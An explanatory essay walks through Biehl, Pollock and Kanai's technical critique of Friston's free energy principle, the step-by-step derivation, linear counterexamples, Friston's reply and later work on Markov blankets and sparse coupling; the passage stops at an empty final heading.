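# Biehl, Pollock and Kanai's technical critique of the free energy principle

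## What does the free energy principle claim, and how was it first derived?

The free energy principle is a mathematical thesis that any system that persists behind a statistical boundary will look as if it infers what lies beyond that boundary. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, first proposed it as a theory of the brain and later extended it to cells, organisms and eventually anything that keeps itself separate from its surroundings. His *Life as we know it* (2013) contains what he called a "heuristic proof" of the principle. That proof was the main target of *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, published in the journal *Entropy* in February 2021, in which Martin Biehl, Felix Pollock and Ryota Kanai showed that several steps of the argument fail. Biehl and Kanai worked at Araya, a company in Tokyo, and Pollock at Monash University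 in Australia.

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) trace an older form of the argument to 2006 in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*. In this version, a living thing must stop its states from scattering over everything that is physically possible. Minimising a quantity called free energy is a workable way of doing this, so living things must minimise it. In 2013 Friston admitted that this was "somewhat tautological" and reversed the argument: "any system that exists will appear to minimize free energy". Minimising free energy is also a standard way of doing Bayesian inference, which means working out how probable hypotheses are given some data. So anything that exists would appear to do Bayesian inference too.

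The word "appear" matters here. Nobody claims that a cell does sums. In their reply to the critique, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, write that a persisting thing "can be construed as" performing an elementary kind of inference. That is still a substantive claim. It requires a rule that assigns to each internal state of the system a probability distribution over what is outside, and it requires the physical motion of the system to match the motion that would make this distribution a good one. Whether such a rule exists is a mathematical question with a definite answer. (Engineers can also build agents that minimise free energy by design, under the name active inference. The critique leaves that work alone.)

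### The system and its steady state

Friston starts from a random dynamical system, a collection of variables x that change according to

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x describes everything in the model, both the cell and the fluid around it. The function f, usually called the flow, gives how fast and in what direction the variables tend to move from their current values. The term ω is Gaussian noise, which perturbs them.

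Friston assumes that the system is ergodic, which roughly means that the share of time it spends in each region settles to a fixed value over time. These long-run shares make up the steady-state density p*(x), which Biehl and colleagues call the ergodic density. The variables themselves keep changing. In an example from Millidge and colleagues, someone keeps stirring coffee and cream, and the cream stays evenly spread while the liquid keeps moving.

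The variables then fall into four groups. In a thermostat, the external states ψ would be the temperature of the room, the sensory states s would be the sensor's reading, the active states a would be the heater's setting, and the internal states λ would be the state of the control circuit. Friston's own example is a cell, where λ stands for the chemistry inside, s for the surface membrane, and a for structures such as the actin filaments that support the membrane from within.

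### Two meanings of a Markov blanket

Friston calls the sensory and active states together a Markov blanket. The term comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and relies on the idea of conditional independence. Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if p(x,y|z) = p(x|z) p(y|z), which means that once you know Z, learning X gives you no further information about Y.

Pearl worked with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the variables that depend directly on it and never form a loop. A Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables that, once known, makes it independent of all the rest. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, construct one from the variable's parents, its children, and its children's other parents. An example shows why the other parents are included. A thermostat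 might read "cold" because the room is cold or because its sensor is faulty. Given the reading, learning that the sensor is faulty changes how likely it is that the room is cold, so a blanket around the room temperature has to include the fault.

Pearl used the blanket to identify which variables a statistician can ignore in a calculation. Friston made it the boundary of a thing. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, treat the 2013 paper as emblematic of this change. They distinguish "Pearl blankets" from "Friston blankets", and credit the second name to Biehl. On Friston's account, the surface of a cell may be a blanket, but a candle flame cannot have one because the flux of gas molecules destroys any pattern of interaction almost at once.

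In a thermostat, influence runs in a loop, from room to sensor to circuit to heater and back to the room. A Bayesian network allows no loops, so the term "Markov blanket" needs a definition for systems of this kind. Biehl and colleagues found two in the literature.

Under Condition 1, the flow of ψ and s may depend only on (ψ, s, a), and the flow of a and λ only on (s, a, λ). The room therefore does not act directly on the heater setting or the circuit, and the circuit does not act directly on the sensor or the room. Friston wrote this condition into his 2013 equations.

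Condition 2 is a rule about statistics, and it appears in later papers by Friston and others. Once s and a are given, the joint steady-state density of the external and internal states must split into a product:

p*(ψ,λ|s,a) = p*(ψ|s,a) p*(λ|s,a)

If you know the sensor reading and the heater setting at some moment, you learn nothing more about the room from the state of the circuit at that moment. This condition is much closer to Pearl's definition, though it concerns a probability density over simultaneous states and involves no arrows.

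Friston also used a simulation to argue for the principle. It ran a "primordial soup" of 128 particles for 2,048 simulated seconds. Each particle had a position and a chemical state, and interacted only with particles nearby. Friston recorded which particles had been coupled over the last 256 seconds, treated the eight most interconnected as the inside, and identified their blanket as their parents, their children and their children's other parents. The blanket surrounded the inside, much like a membrane. When Friston stopped the blanket or internal particles from affecting their neighbours' chemistry, the structure fell apart.

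The test for inference was whether the internal chemistry predicted the movements of the 82 external particles. For five of them, the prediction was better than for any particle in a control analysis that reversed the external movements in time. This is decent evidence of a statistical link between inside and outside, but weak evidence of inference, because two things that interact through a shared boundary will usually be correlated anyway. The general claim therefore has to rest on the proof.

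### Free energy

The proof uses the KL divergence to measure how far one probability distribution is from another. The KL divergence of q from p is the average of ln(q/p) under q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

In ordinary statistics the setting is this. You have some data D and want the posterior p(H|D), the probability of each hypothesis H given the data. Often nobody can compute it. So you pick a manageable distribution q(H), called the variational density, and adjust it to bring down the variational free energy:

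F = −ln p(D) + KL[q(H) || p(H|D)]

The first term, often called surprisal, is large when the data are improbable. While the data stay fixed, adjusting q does not change this term, so any fall in F must come from the KL divergence, which means that q has moved closer to the posterior. Minimising F therefore counts as approximate Bayesian inference. It is useful when the posterior cannot be computed, because F also equals the average under q of ln q(H) − ln p(H,D), which does not contain the posterior.

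In an example with made-up numbers, the thermostat reads "cold", which it does 20 per cent of the time. Given that reading, the room is cold with probability 0.9. If q starts at fifty-fifty, the KL divergence is about 0.51 and the surprisal is 1.61, so F is 2.12. Changing q to 0.9 and 0.1 reduces the KL divergence to zero and F to 1.61, the lowest it can be for this reading.

Friston's version puts the physical system in place of the statistician:

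F(s,a,λ) = −ln p*(s,a,λ) + KL[q(ψ|λ) || p*(ψ|s,a,λ)]

The hypotheses are now the possible external states. The "posterior" p*(ψ|s,a,λ) is the long-run distribution of external states given the sensory, active and internal states. Each value of the internal states λ specifies a variational density q(ψ|λ), which is also a distribution over external states. The reader is supposed to think of this density as the system's belief.

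Biehl and colleagues point out that the standard method assumes fixed data, which the parameters of q cannot affect. That assumption fails here because λ influences a, which influences the external states and, through them, s. The data therefore keep changing, partly because of the "belief" itself. λ appears in the surprisal term as well as in q, so that term is no longer constant when λ changes. Biehl and colleagues call the consequences of dropping the assumption non-trivial and set them aside.

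### The six steps

Biehl and colleagues divide the 2013 argument into six steps. (The journal version numbers them 2 to 7 and the preprint 1 to 6; the numbers below are the preprint's.)

Step 1 rewrites the flow in terms of the steady-state density:

f(x) = (Γ + R) ∇ln p*(x)

∇ln p* is the gradient of the log density, which points in the direction in which ln p* rises fastest. The matrix Γ describes the strength of the noise. Multiplying the gradient by Γ gives a motion towards more probable states, which at steady state exactly offsets the spreading caused by the noise. The matrix R is antisymmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses the sign of every entry. Multiplying a vector by such a matrix gives a vector at right angles to the original. The R part of the motion, called the solenoidal flow, corresponds to the stirring in the coffee. It therefore runs along the contours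 of equal probability and leaves p* unchanged.

Suppose there are two variables and p* is a round Gaussian hill centred on zero. Let Γ be the identity matrix, and let R have r in its upper right corner and −r in its lower left. The formula then gives a flow of (−x₁ − r x₂, −x₂ + r x₁). The average motion heads straight for the top of the hill if r = 0 and spirals in otherwise, but the long-run density is the same hill for every r. Friston compares the combined motion to "walking up a winding mountain path".

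Step 2 narrows this down to the internal and active states. By Condition 1 their flow does not depend on ψ, so averaging it over the external states changes nothing on the left of the equation. On the right, the same averaging turns the density over all four groups into p*(s,a,λ), the density with ψ averaged out. Friston arrives at

f_λ = (Γ_λλ + R_λλ) ∇_λ ln p*(s,a,λ)

where the subscripts pick out the parts of the matrices that connect internal states with internal states, and ∇_λ is the gradient with respect to λ alone. The active states get the same equation with a in place of λ. Friston found this "quite revealing". The internal states have no direct access to the external ones, and still they climb a density that the external states helped to shape, as though they knew where they were in relation to the world outside.

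The free energy lemma is step 3. It asserts that for any steady-state density there is a free energy F, built from some variational density q(ψ|λ), that describes the same flow:

f_λ = −(Γ_λλ + R_λλ) ∇_λ F(s,a,λ)

and likewise for a. The minus sign is there because the states now go down F where they previously went up ln p*. Since F is defined by means of q, the lemma amounts to saying that a suitable q exists. Friston describes q as "arbitrary" and writes it as depending on λ alone, and Biehl and colleagues take this at face value.

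Step 4 compares the two equations. They describe the same flow, and F differs from −ln p*(s,a,λ) only by the KL divergence, so the KL divergence must contribute nothing to the flow. Friston concludes that its gradients with respect to a and λ are zero.

In step 5 Friston reads the zero gradients as a sign that the divergence has reached its minimum, and the minimum as a sign that the two distributions coincide:

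q(ψ|λ) = p*(ψ|s,a,λ)

In step 6, Friston interprets the equation. The right-hand side is what a perfect Bayesian reasoner would believe about the external states, given the sensory, active and internal states. The left-hand side is the belief that the internal states encode. Because the two are equal, Friston writes, the internal states "will appear to have solved the problem of Bayesian inference". After the proof, Friston speaks a little more loosely of approximate inference, which becomes exact when the two densities have the same form. Friston also extends the argument to action. The KL divergence cannot be negative, so F is never smaller than the surprisal. The long-run average of surprisal is entropy, which measures how widely the states scatter. A system whose active states keep F low would therefore appear to hold itself together, which connects the argument to biology.

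## Which steps of the derivation fail?

Biehl and colleagues accept step 1 with reservations and find fault with steps 2 to 5, which leaves the Bayesian interpretation in step 6 without support. They make their case in six numbered observations. For most of these, they give a system that meets all the stated assumptions but lacks the property Friston derives from them.

All the counterexamples are linear systems with Gaussian noise (Ornstein–Uhlenbeck processes). Their flow is f(x) = Mx, where M is a constant matrix and an entry such as M_λs sets how strongly s affects the flow of λ. Friston's claim covers every ergodic system with a Markov blanket, so a single exception refutes it, even if that system is far simpler than a cell.

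Linear systems also avoid a difficulty with step 1. The formula f = (Γ + R)∇ln p* comes from earlier work that assumes Gaussian noise without memory, and Friston treats Γ and R as constants, although in nonlinear systems they can change from one state to another. In a linear system they really are constant. (One of the journal's referees for Biehl and colleagues thought that the formula should survive noise with memory. The counterexamples do not depend on who is right about that.)

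### Zeros in two different matrices

The steady-state density of a linear system is a Gaussian centred on zero:

p*(x) = (1/Z) exp(−½ Σ U_ij x_i x_j)

Z is a constant that makes the total probability one, the sum runs over all pairs of variables, and U is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The only term in the exponent that contains both ψ and λ is U_ψλ ψλ. If U_ψλ is zero, then for fixed s and a the exponent is a sum of one part that involves ψ and another that involves λ. The exponential of a sum is a product, so the density splits into a factor for ψ and a factor for λ, as Condition 2 requires. A zero in the covariance matrix would instead mean that ψ and λ are uncorrelated when s and a are unknown.

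In a linear system, both definitions of a Markov blanket require certain matrix entries to be zero. Condition 1, the rule about influence, requires M_aψ, M_λψ, M_sλ and M_ψλ to be zero. Condition 2, the rule about statistics, requires U_ψλ to be zero. Step 1 links the two matrices through M = −(Γ + R)U. If Γ is the identity matrix and there is no solenoidal flow (R = 0), then M = −U and Condition 1 guarantees Condition 2. If R is not zero, it mixes the rows of U, so an entry can be zero in one matrix but not in the other.

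Observation 1 is that neither condition implies the other. The first counterexample has one variable in each group and noise of unit strength. Every influence that Condition 1 allows between two different variables has the strength −2/3:

| Flow of | from ψ | from s | from a | from λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ | −1 | −2/3 | −2/3 | 0 |
| s | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 | 0 |
| a | 0 | −2/3 | −1 | −2/3 |
| λ | 0 | −2/3 | −2/3 | −1 |

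The zeros are where Condition 1 requires them, but solving for the steady state gives U_ψλ = −12/85, which corresponds to a partial correlation of about 0.15 between ψ and λ. (A partial correlation is the correlation that remains after accounting for the other variables, here s and a.) So although the external state ψ and the internal state λ don't influence each other directly, you can still learn a little about one from the other, even when you know the whole blanket.

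This is because Condition 2 concerns a single moment. At that moment, ψ and λ are still responding to slightly earlier values of s and a, which cannot be fully recovered from the present values.

Conversely, Condition 2 does not imply Condition 1. If all four variables are independent, as in the round Gaussian hill used to illustrate step 1, Condition 2 holds trivially. But if the solenoidal flow rotates the state in the ψ–λ plane, ψ and λ drive each other directly, which breaks Condition 1.

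In 2019, Friston claimed in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* that the first condition implies the second. It does not, so anyone who writes "Markov blanket" in this literature has to say which condition they mean. Biehl and colleagues mostly grant Friston both conditions for the rest of their critique, which makes their remaining objections harder to avoid.

### The missing solenoidal terms

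In step 2 Friston averages the flow over the external states. When Biehl and colleagues do the same averaging, they get more terms than Friston did:

f_λ = [R_λs ∇_s + R_λa ∇_a + (Γ_λλ + R_λλ) ∇_λ] ln p*(s,a,λ)

Friston's 2013 version omits the terms with R_λs and R_λa, and its equation for the active states omits the corresponding terms. His 2019 version restores the coupling between a and λ but still omits the terms that involve s. Observation 2 is that neither version holds in general, even for systems that satisfy both Markov blanket conditions.

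A smaller example than the one in the critique shows that the lost terms matter a good deal. In this simple case of sensing, s fluctuates on its own, with f_s = −s, and λ follows it, with f_λ = −λ + s/2. With unit noise, the gradient of ln p* with respect to λ is −(16/17)(λ − s/4). According to Friston's equation, λ should therefore move toward s/4, but it actually moves toward s/2. Adding back the missing solenoidal term, R_λs ∇_s ln p*, gives exactly the right flow.

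In a linear system, influence between two variables can be one-way only if solenoidal flow connects at least one of them with any other variable. Friston's equation leaves out the coupling between s and λ, which is what makes s a sensor.

One could of course save step 2 by assuming that the awkward terms are zero. Friston's 2019 work contains an assumption of this sort, which Biehl and colleagues call Condition 3: solenoidal flow does not couple ψ to λ, and does not couple either of them to s or a. Parr, Da Costa and Friston, in a paper of the same year, adopt it together with Condition 1. Observation 3 concerns the price. Condition 1 says that λ does not act on s. If influence between them has to be mutual or absent, s does not act on λ either. By the same reasoning, a does not act on ψ. What remains is a chain,

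ψ – s – a – λ

in which each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours. In a thermostat of this kind, the control circuit would get no signal from the sensor except by way of the heater setting, and the heater would not warm the room except by way of the sensor. Biehl and colleagues reasonably doubt that "sensory" and "active" are still suitable names.

Observation 3 is worded slightly too strongly, though. Condition 3 permits solenoidal flow between s and a, and with that flow the chain need not follow. In one counterexample, the noise is unit, R_sa = 1, the diagonal entries of U are 1, U_ψs, U_ψa and U_aλ are 1/4, U_sλ is −1/4, and the other entries are zero. Conditions 1, 2 and 3 all hold, but M_λs is 1/4, so the sensory state influences the internal one. The chain does follow if R_sa is also zero, which Parr, Da Costa and Friston assumed, so the objection to their paper stands.

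How much the missing terms restrict the principle depends partly on the empirical question of which systems exist. The required structure arises in only a very narrow class of linear, weakly coupled systems, according to *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022).

### Why the free energy lemma is false

A referee of Biehl and colleagues' paper expected that Friston's equations could be generalised to include the missing terms. The longer equation above does this for step 2, but it does not help with step 3, the free energy lemma, which is supposed to give the system beliefs.

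A proof of the lemma would have to produce a suitable q(ψ|λ), or at least show that there must be one. Friston offers instead an argument about what follows if q exists. Biehl and colleagues therefore asked what q would have to be like. As in step 4, the flow comes out right only if the KL divergence adds nothing to it:

(Γ_aa + R_aa) ∇_a KL = 0 and (Γ_λλ + R_λλ) ∇_λ KL = 0

When noise reaches every active and internal variable, the matrices multiplying the two gradients can be inverted, so both gradients must be zero. They must be zero at every combination of s, a and λ, because the lemma describes the flow everywhere.

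Observation 4 is that such a q may not exist. In the simplest of the three counterexamples, the active state a drives the external state ψ. With unit noise, f_a = −a and f_ψ = −ψ + a/2, the distribution of ψ given s, a and λ is normal with mean a/4 and variance 17/16. The mean is a/4 rather than a/2 because ψ responds to a with a lag. Both Markov blanket conditions and the simplified equations of step 2 hold, so the example meets all of Friston's conditions.

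Now take any candidate q(ψ|λ) and write m(λ) for its mean. Its divergence from the posterior is

KL = (8/17) E_q[(ψ − a/4)²] + terms that do not contain a

where E_q is the average under q. Differentiating with respect to a gives

∇_a KL = −(4/17) (m(λ) − a/4)

For a given λ, this divergence is zero only at a = 4m(λ). But the active state fluctuates, and a can take any value for a given λ. The posterior changes with a, while q depends only on λ, so q cannot match the posterior at every value of a. For example, if q has mean 0 and variance 17/16, it matches the posterior at a = 0, but at a = 4 the divergence is 8/17, or about 0.47. No other choice of q removes the dependence on a, so the lemma is false for this system.

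The calculation in this example also rules out the lemma for any linear system that obeys the simplified equations and has one noisy variable in each group, provided that a carries information about ψ that s does not. Most systems whose actions have effects probably meet that last condition. Biehl and colleagues also give a counterexample for each of the two longer versions of the equations, with the solenoidal terms partly or fully restored, so step 3 still fails when step 2 is repaired.

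Letting q depend on s and a as well as λ can make the lemma true. If q is then set equal to the posterior p*(ψ|s,a,λ), the divergence is zero everywhere and F equals −ln p*(s,a,λ). But the lemma is then trivial, since it holds for any system when the "belief" is defined as the correct posterior. Under Condition 2, the posterior also does not depend on λ once s and a are given, so the internal states would have no part in encoding it.

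### From zero gradients to equal densities

If the lemma does hold for some system, steps 4 and 5 are supposed to show that it implies zero gradients, and that zero gradients imply the equality q(ψ|λ) = p*(ψ|s,a,λ).

Step 4 has only a small gap. The gradients must be zero if the matrices Γ + R for the active and internal states are invertible, which they are whenever Γ is positive definite, meaning that noise acts in every direction. If some variable has no noise of its own, a gradient might be nonzero and still contribute nothing to the flow. Biehl and colleagues do not know whether this can happen in an ergodic system with a Markov blanket, but say Friston would need to exclude it.

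Step 5 is much worse. Friston infers from the zero gradient that the divergence has reached its minimum. But the gradients with respect to a and λ are zero everywhere, so the divergence does not vary with a or λ and has no particular minimum to reach. The inference might be fair if the gradients were zero only at a single point. Even then, the minimum of the KL divergence need not be zero, because the family q(ψ|λ) may have no member that matches the posterior.

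Observation 5 shows how large the distance can be. One example is the chain ψ – s – a – λ with unit noise and no solenoidal flow, in which each variable decays at rate 1 and neighbours are coupled with strength 1/2. For instance, f_λ = −λ + a/2. Both blanket conditions hold. Given the other variables, ψ has a normal distribution with mean s/2 and variance 1.

For q, choose a normal distribution with variance 1 and a fixed mean m, the same for every value of λ. Two normal distributions with variance 1 differ by half the squared distance between their means, so

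KL = ½(m − s/2)²

Neither a nor λ appears in this expression, so both gradients are zero. F therefore gives the correct flow for the active and internal states, and the lemma holds for every choice of m. With m = 10 and s = 0, however, the divergence is 50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and it grows without limit as m increases. The "belief" is that the external state is near 10, but its actual distribution is centred on 0. The internal state λ follows the flow given in the lemma, while the belief it supposedly encodes never changes.

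Another choice of q would not do much better. For an arbitrary q(ψ|λ) in this system, the divergence contains the term −(s/2)m(λ), where m(λ) is again the mean of q. The lemma requires the divergence not to vary with λ at any value of s, so m(λ) must be constant. The best constant is 0, which is what you would guess about ψ without sensory input.

Exact equality would require even more. Under Condition 2, the posterior depends only on s and a, while q depends only on λ. If the two are equal for every combination of s, a and λ, neither can depend on any of these variables, so the external states are independent of the rest of the system. The equality that Friston interprets as a solution to the problem of inference could then hold only if the sensory states carried no information about the external states.

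The abstract of the critique contradicts Observation 5 by stating that the lemma, "when it does hold", implies that the two densities are equal. A referee's report on an earlier submission by Biehl and colleagues quotes almost the same sentence, so the sentence is probably left over from a previous draft. The example above shows that the body of the paper is right on this point.

### How far the critique reaches

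Friston, Sengupta and Auletta made a similar argument in 2014 using generalised coordinates, in which each variable comes with its velocity, acceleration and so on. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai point out in Observation 6 that any ordinary system can be translated into these coordinates as an infinite set of independent copies, so the counterexamples to the lemma and to the equality also apply there. In their reply, Friston and colleagues set this observation aside as a recapitulation.

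Biehl and colleagues softened their wording between versions. Their first two preprints, posted in January and February 2020, described "errors", while the abstract published a year later described "technical issues". One referee had asked them to "tone down their statements", while agreeing that Friston's argument was "certainly not a rigorous mathematical proof yet". Their mathematical verdict softened less, and the published abstract still calls the original lemma "wrong" when taken at face value.

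Biehl and colleagues fault only specific arguments in specific papers. They leave open whether anyone can fix those arguments, and write that the problems "do not rule out conclusively" that the general ideas are worth pursuing. A counterexample shows that a conclusion does not hold for every system of a given kind, but it may still hold for a narrower class that nobody has yet described. Observations 4 and 5 also do not apply to later papers in which Friston and others tie q to the most likely internal state given s and a. Biehl and colleagues regard this later version as a different theory with its own difficulties.

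## Does the reply by Friston and colleagues repair the argument?

Friston and colleagues posted their reply on 5 February 2020, less than four weeks after the first version of the critique, and *Entropy* published it in August 2021. They write that, of the points Biehl, Pollock and Kanai raise, "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They suggest reading the paper as a critique of early formulations, with their implicit assumptions and incomplete proofs, rather than of the principle itself. They therefore defend a revised theory that covers fewer systems, places weaker requirements on a belief, and uses a different quantity to encode it.

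### Restricting the principle to sparse coupling

According to Observation 1, a boundary in influence (Condition 1) and a boundary in statistics (Condition 2) do not guarantee each other. Friston and colleagues agree that this is "generally true". They answer that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both conditions, and only where the statistical boundary comes from sparse coupling, meaning that no variable is influenced by all the others. They admit that early papers did not make this explicit, and call much of the critique "completely understandable in light of this omission".

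Requiring both conditions is not enough, since the counterexamples to the free energy lemma already satisfy both. Friston and colleagues therefore add that solenoidal flow must not couple the active and internal states with the sensory and external ones, so R_ψa, R_ψλ, R_sa and R_sλ must all be zero. R_ψs and R_aλ may take any value, and Friston and colleagues expect these two couplings to be common in nature, for instance where an eardrum vibrates with the air (R_ψs) or pacemaker circuits drive breathing (R_aλ).

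This repairs step 2 for the systems that remain. The solenoidal terms that Friston dropped in 2013 vanish, except for R_aλ, which fits into the equation once active and internal states form a single block.

In linear systems the restriction also produces the blanket. By Condition 1, the flows of ψ and s do not depend on λ. With no solenoidal coupling across the divide, the block of Γ + R belonging to ψ and s, multiplied by the column (U_ψλ, U_sλ), is therefore zero. If noise reaches every variable in the block, the block is invertible, so U_ψλ and U_sλ are both zero. The flows of a and λ do not depend on ψ, and the same reasoning gives U_ψa = 0. The remaining links in U form the chain ψ–s–a–λ, the pattern in the formula that Friston and colleagues adopt.

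This is a chain of statistical dependence, and direct influence can still skip a link. Multiplying out M = −(Γ + R)U gives M_ψa = −R_ψs U_sa, so the active state can drive the external state only if U_sa is not zero, in which case a and s also drive each other directly. A thermostat's heater could warm the room only if the heater setting also acted directly on the sensor, and the sensor directly on the heater setting. The formula therefore does not cover an ordinary thermostat, where influence runs one way round a loop. Friston and colleagues mention such circular arrangements as an interesting alternative structure.

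The restriction excludes the system behind Observation 4, in which a drives ψ and nothing drives a, because that system needs solenoidal coupling across the divide (R_ψa = −1/4). The theory therefore leaves out a very simple case of action affecting the world. The chain behind Observation 5 has no solenoidal flow (R = 0) and its U has the required pattern, so it meets every condition in the reply, but its "belief" about the external state can still be arbitrarily wrong.

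### How wrong may the belief be?

Friston and colleagues call this last point "unremarkable" and say that the size of the divergence does not matter. If the divergence has the same value everywhere, F and surprisal have the same slopes, and a system that descends one also descends the other.

That repairs the equations of motion. In the chain, the divergence does not vary with a or λ, so F gives their correct flow for any fixed mean m of the belief. But it does not make the belief more accurate, because the belief stays at m whatever happens outside.

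A stricter test would also require the divergence to stay constant across sensory states. The case m = 10 fails this test, because the divergence falls from 50 nats at s = 0 to zero at s = 20. A belief that was always ten units too high would pass, and it would at least track the external state, like a clock that is always ten minutes fast. But Friston and colleagues say that a constant divergence is not guaranteed. They explain that anyone who could compute the divergence would use surprisal directly and not need variational free energy. This explains why a statistician cannot check the divergence. But a statistician also picks q to keep the divergence small, which nobody does for a cell.

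The reply requires the divergence to be only roughly constant. To test this weaker condition, take the Observation 4 system again, ignoring for now that the sparse coupling rule excludes it. With q fixed at mean 0 and variance 17/16, the lemma predicts f_a = −(18/17)a, while the true flow is −a. Many people would accept this error of about 6 per cent. But if a drives ψ with strength 2 instead of 1/2, the predicted flow is 50 per cent too fast. So the approximation works when actions barely affect the world, and in that case a belief about what the actions did is of little use to the internal states.

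Friston and colleagues offer two readings. In the first, q is defined as the posterior, so the inference is exact but, as they acknowledge, nothing specifies how the internal states encode it. In the second, q has some definite form, and the system is only "approximating approximate Bayesian inference". They add that the principle "is not claiming that self-organisation to steady-state minimizes variational free energy", but Friston's slogan in 2013 was that any system that exists will appear to minimize it.

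### Beliefs in the expected internal state

The most substantial change is to what the belief q depends on. In the 2013 proof, q depends on λ, the current internal state. In the reply, it depends on the expected internal state given the blanket, λ̄(s,a), which is the average of λ over all occasions when the blanket is in state (s,a). Friston and colleagues say that Observation 4 ignores this definition and "can therefore be discounted", but concede that Friston did not specify it in his 2013 paper. They say the inference now "emerges only in expectation", and compare this with how neuroscientists average a brain's responses over many presentations of the same stimulus.

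Biehl and colleagues object to this version using the data processing inequality, a theorem by which computing a function of some data cannot add information about anything else. The expected internal state λ̄ is by definition a function of s and a alone, so it contains no information about ψ that s and a do not, and it is unclear in what sense the internal states do the encoding. The problem is that anyone who knows the blanket state and the steady-state density can calculate λ̄ without looking inside the system, and that the system may never be in the state λ̄. The inequality by itself is harmless, because no brain can know more about a scene than its senses deliver.

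There is also the question of whether λ̄ determines a belief at all. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, answer it for systems with a Gaussian steady state. Write b for the blanket state and ψ̄(b) for the expected external state given b. They look for a function σ, the synchronisation map, with

σ(λ̄(b)) = ψ̄(b) for every b

They prove that such a map exists if and only if any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state:

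λ̄(b₁) = λ̄(b₂) implies ψ̄(b₁) = ψ̄(b₂)

If this holds, Friston and colleagues define q(ψ|λ) as a normal distribution with mean σ(λ) and the same covariance as the true posterior. At λ = λ̄(b), q then equals the posterior exactly. This is a real theorem, and it supplies a definite q and a condition under which q is correct, both of which the 2013 argument lacked.

The chain fails the condition. Its expected external state is ψ̄ = s/2 and its expected internal state is λ̄ = a/2. The expected internal state is 0 at both (s,a) = (0,0) and (s,a) = (2,0), but the expected external state is 0 at the first point and 1 at the second, so no function can map the expected internal state to the expected external state.

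The same arithmetic applies to every linear system that obeys the reply's sparse coupling rule and has noise in every variable. Since U_ψa and U_sλ are zero, ψ̄ depends only on s and λ̄ only on a. The repaired beliefs need a map from λ̄ to ψ̄, which can exist only if ψ̄ does not vary with s, and in that case the external states are statistically independent of the whole system. Da Costa and colleagues show that a map exists with probability 1 if the entries of U linking internal states to the blanket are random and there are at least as many internal variables as blanket variables. But the sparse coupling rule that secures the blanket also sets U_λs to zero, so those entries are not random, and extra internal variables do not help.

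Da Costa and colleagues avoid the conflict because their theorem assumes only Condition 2. They point out themselves that internal and external states may still influence each other directly, and give an example with a single blanket variable b:

f_ψ = −ψ − 1.5b − 2λ and f_λ = 2ψ + 0.5b − λ

Here ψ̄ and λ̄ are both −b/2, so the map between them exists and is the identity. But ψ and λ act on each other more strongly than b acts on either, so b is hardly a boundary in the ordinary sense.

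The example also shows how much depends on the averaging. Given b, the momentary λ fluctuates around −b/2 with variance 1/2. The belief read off the average of λ is exactly right, but a belief read off λ at a single moment diverges from the posterior by 1/2 nat on average. A fixed belief with mean 0 diverges by only 1/4 nat on average, so on a single occasion you would usually do better to ignore λ.

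Miguel Aguilera and three colleagues found a related problem with averages in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*. Some of the proponents' derivations treat the average flow at a given blanket state as the rate at which the expected state changes, but these quantities are different. In the chain, f_λ = −λ + a/2, and averaging over λ for a fixed blanket gives −a/2 + a/2 = 0, but the expected internal state a/2 changes whenever a changes. Averaging over all the histories that could have led to a blanket state discards the history that determines what the system does next. Aguilera and colleagues recognise that Friston and colleagues make only the weaker claim about averages in their reply, and compare that claim with the statement that a population of organisms maximises fitness on average, from which we can infer little about what any one organism will do.

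In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, a comment from the proponents' side, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) accept that the earlier papers were ambiguous on this point. They disagree with how Aguilera and colleagues treat surprisal and free energy, in particular their gradients and minima, but that dispute does not affect the calculation for the chain.

### When does coupling produce a blanket?

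The reply's rule about solenoidal flow is sufficient for a blanket in linear systems, but it leaves open how many real systems obey it. Aguilera and colleagues concluded that suitable linear systems must lack the asymmetries between perception and action that living things normally have. The thermostat calculation above shows how such a symmetry arises. With unit noise and one variable in each group, the reply's formula makes M_sa and M_as both equal to −U_sa, so the sensor and heater setting must affect each other equally strongly. Aguilera and colleagues expect nonlinear systems to do no better, because stronger and more complicated interactions couple the inside to the outside even more. That is a reasonable guess, but their calculations do not cover nonlinear systems.

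Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, reply to Aguilera and colleagues and concede the main point: sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket. They then derive the exact condition for linear systems. If λ does not directly influence ψ, then U_ψλ = 0 if and only if

R_ψs U_sλ + R_ψa U_aλ + R_ψλ U_λλ = 0

Each product is a two-step route from ψ to λ, first through solenoidal flow and then through statistical dependence. A blanket exists when there are no such routes or when they cancel exactly.

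Heins and Da Costa argue that one could expect this in nature, at least in large systems where each component interacts with only a few neighbours. R and U would then consist mostly of zeros. The sum above multiplies a row of R by a column of U, and two long vectors with few non-zero entries probably have no non-zero entries in the same position, so the sum is probably zero.

There are two difficulties with this. First, if U is sparse, most pairs of variables are already conditionally independent, which is close to what the argument is meant to establish. Second, a blanket needs the sum to be zero for every pair of internal and external variables. If each vector has 1,000 entries, of which three in random positions are not zero, the chance of an overlap is about 0.9 per cent for each pair. But 100 internal and 100 external variables make 10,000 pairs, so about 90 would fail. In real tissue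 the non-zero entries would not be in random positions, and distant variables would have no neighbours in common. The remaining failures would therefore lie near the boundary, where the blanket is supposed to be. Heins and Da Costa leave testing their locality assumption in realistic models to future work.

They also examine the sparse coupling conjecture, a stronger claim that Friston and others had put forward for a "generic class of systems". It says that if either of two variables has no direct influence on the other, the two are conditionally independent given all the rest:

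M_uv M_vu = 0 implies U_uv = 0

This is false as a general rule. In the two-variable sensor from the discussion of step 2, λ follows s and does not act back on it, but U_sλ is −4/17. Heins and Da Costa prove the conjecture for linear systems that have a blanket and no solenoidal coupling across it. For nonlinear systems, where R can change from state to state, they must also assume that the solenoidal coupling between two variables depends only on those two.

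### From states to paths

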